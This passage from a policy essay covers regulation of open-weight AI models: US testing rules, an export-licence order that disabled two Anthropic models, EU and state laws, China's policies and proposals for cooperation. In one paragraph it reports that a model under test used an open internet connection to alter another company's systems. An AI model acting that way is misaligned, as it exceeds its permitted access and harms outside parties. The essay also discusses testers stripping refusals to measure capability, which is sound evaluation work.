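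| International bodies | Little experience with AI so far | Depends on their members | Potentially the highest | Wide in principle, weak in practice |

Governments come closest to being suitable decision-makers because they can combine legal authority with specialist knowledge. But they also have their own interests. For example, an intelligence agency that tests a model's hacking skills may want to use those skills itself.

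Independent evaluators are better placed to find out what a model can do than to decide whether the public should accept the risk. They can also cause accidents. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that a testing company, Irregular, left an internet connection open while testing Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and that the model used it to alter another company's systems.

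The founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, who firmly supports open weights, proposes in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) that each actor have duties over the choices it controls. Developers would answer for testing and release, platforms for checking the files they distribute, companies for what they let a model do in their products, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars all have legal duties. This division is sensible for most harms. It does less to prevent a biological attack by someone running a model at home, because the only other person with any control over the model is the developer, who loses that control once the weights are public.

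### American rules in 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that invites AI companies to give the government early access to their most capable models. The government gets up to 30 days with a model before the company gives it to outside partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and companies had asked for 14, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026).

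*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) explains that the order directs agencies to create a classified test of how well models can attack computers. The National Security Agency (NSA) then determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". By its own terms, the order does not authorise compulsory licences or approval before release.

In August the administration told companies that the resulting framework would not apply to open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times) reports that the exemption includes Chinese models and that the framework might never become public. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director,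 argued that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours.

A downloadable model that could help someone make a biological weapon is therefore outside the framework, both because its weights are open and because the test covers only cyberattacks. The government can still examine such models in other ways, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and several companies volunteer their models for CAISI testing. But the public learns little about these arrangements. Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026) reports that details of agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

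MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, finds the exemption hard to defend. When he wrote, Meta planned to publish the weights of a successor to Muse Spark 1.1, and he asks why that plan should mean less testing. If anything, the successor needs more, since Meta could fix a hosted model after a bad result but not the copies others had downloaded.

### The order to switch off Fable

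On June 12, ten days after an executive order ruled out compulsory licences, the Commerce Department imposed one on a single company, Anthropic. It required an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Lawfare reported that officials feared users could bypass the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and that this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train it.

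The department issued the order in an unpublished letter. A second letter on June 26 restored access for some trusted partners. Fable returned on July 1 with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that none of this appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

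The legal basis was doubtful too. Export law lets the department tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog says the letter was a notice of this kind. But the essay treats as unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends its model a question and gets a reply. Another Lawfare article expresses doubt that using a model remotely counts as an export.

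The episode shows that a government can act within days when it believes a model is dangerous, and how badly this can go without a published standard. *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) describes American policy as a licensing system that officials deny having, with rules they apparently invent as they go. Anthropic had repeatedly clashed with the administration, and outsiders could not tell whether a company on better terms would have received the same letter.

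Users also learned that Washington could cut off their access to closed models. Kahn reports that more businesses began to consider open models as a fallback. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the letter and advertised that anyone in the world could download it. The restriction on closed models may therefore have increased demand for open models, which no government can switch off.

### Why export controls miss published weights

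The government could restrict Fable because Anthropic still held the weights. American export law generally does not cover information that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. The short-lived January 2025 rule on AI models followed the same principle by exempting published weights. According to *The open weight paradox*, it covered unpublished weights trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

Oddly, a company would have needed a licence to send such weights to a single customer in many countries, but not to post them for the whole world. But there are reasons for the exemption. A rule against publishing raises free-speech objections that a rule about private sales largely avoids, and controlling a file achieves little once people everywhere have copied it.

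Just Security argues against controls on open models because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded one, which would end open access and do little about misuse inside the United States. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) warn in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that export rules meant to prevent biological weapons may be making them more likely.

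Joe Khawam returned to the subject in Lawfare in September 2026 with *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). He accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, meaning places that most users have to pass through. MacCarthy suggests two, the platforms that host downloads and the cloud companies that rent out computers. Amodei's proposal to restrict sales of advanced chips to China would work at an earlier chokepoint, before anyone has trained the model.

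Such controls would work better on large models than on small ones. Kimi K3 needs a cluster of specialised processors, so a ban would stop many people from running it if cloud companies complied. A ban would be much less useful against a model that runs on a desktop computer. In *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, the Atlantic Council asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to one that an American startup had improved or that somebody hosted in Europe. A rule based on a model's capabilities, regardless of its origin, would avoid some of these questions, but officials would have to test every modified version that might be dangerous.

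### Europe, two American states and China

The European Union has binding rules in its AI Act, which excuses developers of free and open-source models from some of the paperwork required for other general-purpose models. This exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can designate others. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, although protection against theft means little once the weights are public.

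Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and it can restrict a model's sale or distribution in the EU. Developers can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose a systemic risk, ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, and go to the EU's courts. This procedure is much clearer than the one Anthropic had in June. But the Commission cannot delete copies outside Europe, and a specialised biological tool may not count as a general-purpose model at all.

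California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar. Neither law requires a licence to publish weights. Disclosure helps outsiders criticise a bad decision, but they may not see the evidence until the weights are already public.

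China matters more than any of these for open weights, because its companies publish the strongest open-weight models. President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai in July to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but in the same speech he warned about how AI was advancing. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) suggests that limits may now be necessary.

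In October China proposed new export controls, and foreign users feared losing access to its open models. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Thorbecke interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing can cut off that access, not that it is doing so now. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the proposal had not ended open release. If China adopts strict controls, its officials could decide which of its open models the rest of the world gets. Foreign users would have little influence over that decision, and officials might base it more on trade or strategy than on the risk from weapons.

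### Testing every capable model

Amodei and MacCarthy both want mandatory testing for open and closed models. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety campaign group, told Geo News that the government must also be able to block a system that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. Without that power, a company could still release a model that failed the tests.

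Testers should remove an open model's refusals themselves and measure what the model can then do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This responds to the common objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy's reply, that people can sometimes defeat a closed model's safeguards too, is weaker.

Critics also say that a ban would stop only law-abiding people. MacCarthy answers that gun laws improve public safety even though criminals break them, and that a ban would drive dangerous models off the main platforms. This is persuasive for common crimes, where stopping most offenders prevents most of the harm. But one person with a copy of a model might be enough to start an epidemic, so the ban would have to take effect before publication and cover foreign developers.

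**Appeal.** A developer should be able to challenge a decision quickly. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Those protections could follow *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court said that a state could review films before release only if the censor acted promptly, carried the burden of proof and had to go to court for a final ruling. A six-month safety test would be hard to fit into such a timetable, so a law could require developers to submit a model while they are still training it.

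Users and the public also need a way to object to officials' decisions. If only the developer can appeal, courts will hear challenges to blocked releases but not to approvals of dangerous models. A scientist who needs a blocked model might also want it released more than a developer who is happy to sell access instead.

The most convincing proof that a model can help make a weapon may be a record of it doing so, which nobody should publish. But a company cannot respond to evidence it never sees, and secrecy can hide weak reasoning. The developer could see the tests of its own model, and a small group of outside scientists with security clearance could check them. A judge could read the evidence in private, as American judges already do with some classified material. The public could still learn the result, the general method and how much the experts disagreed. The National Science Advisory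 Board for Biosecurity did something similar in 2012, when it published its vote and the minority's reasons but kept the security briefing secret.

Regulators can end up serving the companies they regulate. Expensive tests would favour the largest closed laboratories, so the government should pay to test small developers' models and exempt models that are clearly harmless. Others have influence too. Lennett recounts that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks persuaded the White House to postpone the first version of the executive order. MacCarthy attributes the exemption for open weights partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies.

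Preventing the state from abusing its power to block releases is harder. Officials who can block a model because of its weapons knowledge may be tempted to block one because of its political slant or who made it. A published standard limited to mass-casualty weapons would help, as would a fixed deadline after which the developer could release the model unless a court granted an extension.

### A regulator run by the industry

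Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent body that would give AI companies a significant say in safety reviews. The Straits Times compares the proposed body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA's members pay for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

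Such a body could hire experts at industry salaries and update its tests faster than Congress can change a law. It could also copy FINRA's appeals system, which would be a large improvement on an unpublished letter. A broker who loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the Commission and finally to a federal court.

The obvious weakness is capture, because the companies with the most money and staff would probably have the most influence. These are mainly closed laboratories, which would gain from strict rules on open weights. Universities and Chinese companies might have no vote. Enforcement is also a problem. FINRA works partly because a broker needs its permission to do business with the American public, whereas someone who posts free weights online may have no business in the country to lose. Independent directors and a requirement that the government approve every standard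 would reduce the risk of capture but would not solve the enforcement problem.

Only the regulator's own staff and the government's reviewers should see hazardous evidence, because the members compete with one another. A company that learned exactly how a rival's model failed a biology test might gain commercial secrets along with dangerous knowledge.

### Releasing models in return for legal protection

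The Manhattan Institute, a conservative research organisation, wants American companies to publish more open-weight models. The leading laboratories have asked Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including rivals who copy their models. The institute's paper, *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, proposes that any laboratory that accepts this protection should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

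This would give users an American alternative to Chinese models, which made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. Since the scheme is voluntary, it would also raise fewer free-speech problems than a ban. The Manhattan Institute admits that the scheme would need models good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and that few may be both.

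A closed laboratory might prefer to keep its model private, so it would benefit if the model failed the evaluation. It could exaggerate the danger or make little effort to remove hazardous knowledge beforehand. The evaluator would have to guard against this as well as the more familiar problem of a company hiding its model's dangers. Neither the laboratory nor its competitors should choose or pay the evaluator directly.

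Appeals would also have to work differently. A laboratory is unlikely to challenge a finding that excuses it from publishing, so universities and startups that expected to use the model should be able to ask for a second evaluation. The second evaluator could see the hazardous results under the same secrecy rules as the first.

The scheme would not stop a dangerous release by any foreign company, or by a domestic one that never asked for antitrust protection. It is a good way to get more safe models published, but it would have to be combined with another rule for dangerous ones.

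### Cooperation between the United States and China

A rule that the United States and China both applied would cover most developers able to publish a highly capable model. Biological weapons are a promising subject for an agreement because they threaten both countries. Goldsmith's *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* proposes that the two countries agree on standards for screening the development of dangerous biological agents and share intelligence about people who misuse open models.

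Existing international bodies are poorly equipped for this. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no way to check whether members comply, and Goldsmith considers it badly underfunded. He thinks the loss of American leadership and money has also weakened the World Health Organization. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested starting with the G7 group of wealthy democracies, whose governments would adopt common standards in return for access to advanced AI. That might be easier to negotiate, but China is not a member.

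MacCarthy thinks cooperation could work if it stayed narrow and technical, and notes that the two countries already work together against online child abuse and scams. In August, he wanted the United States to raise the subject in talks planned for September. He also argued that the United States would have a stronger position if it required safety testing for access to the American market. The administration gave up that leverage when it exempted open weights before the talks began.

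The two governments would not need to share their most sensitive evidence. Each could test its own companies' models against an agreed standard and tell the other which had passed. They could compare methods on an older model both already had, without exchanging lists of dangerous questions. Neither could be sure the other was testing honestly, but each could check the other's models once the weights were published. They could then find a dangerous model that had supposedly passed, but it would be too late to recall it.

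Developers would still appeal in their own country, so a Chinese company would have much less protection from its government than an American company would. People elsewhere would have no appeal, even though an epidemic could reach them and a ban could deprive them of a model. The weapons agreement could let other countries send observers and ask for a review. The two governments might also use the agreement to protect their own leading companies from smaller rivals. That would be harder to hide if the agreement covered only mass-casualty biological risks and required both governments to publish the number of models they block.
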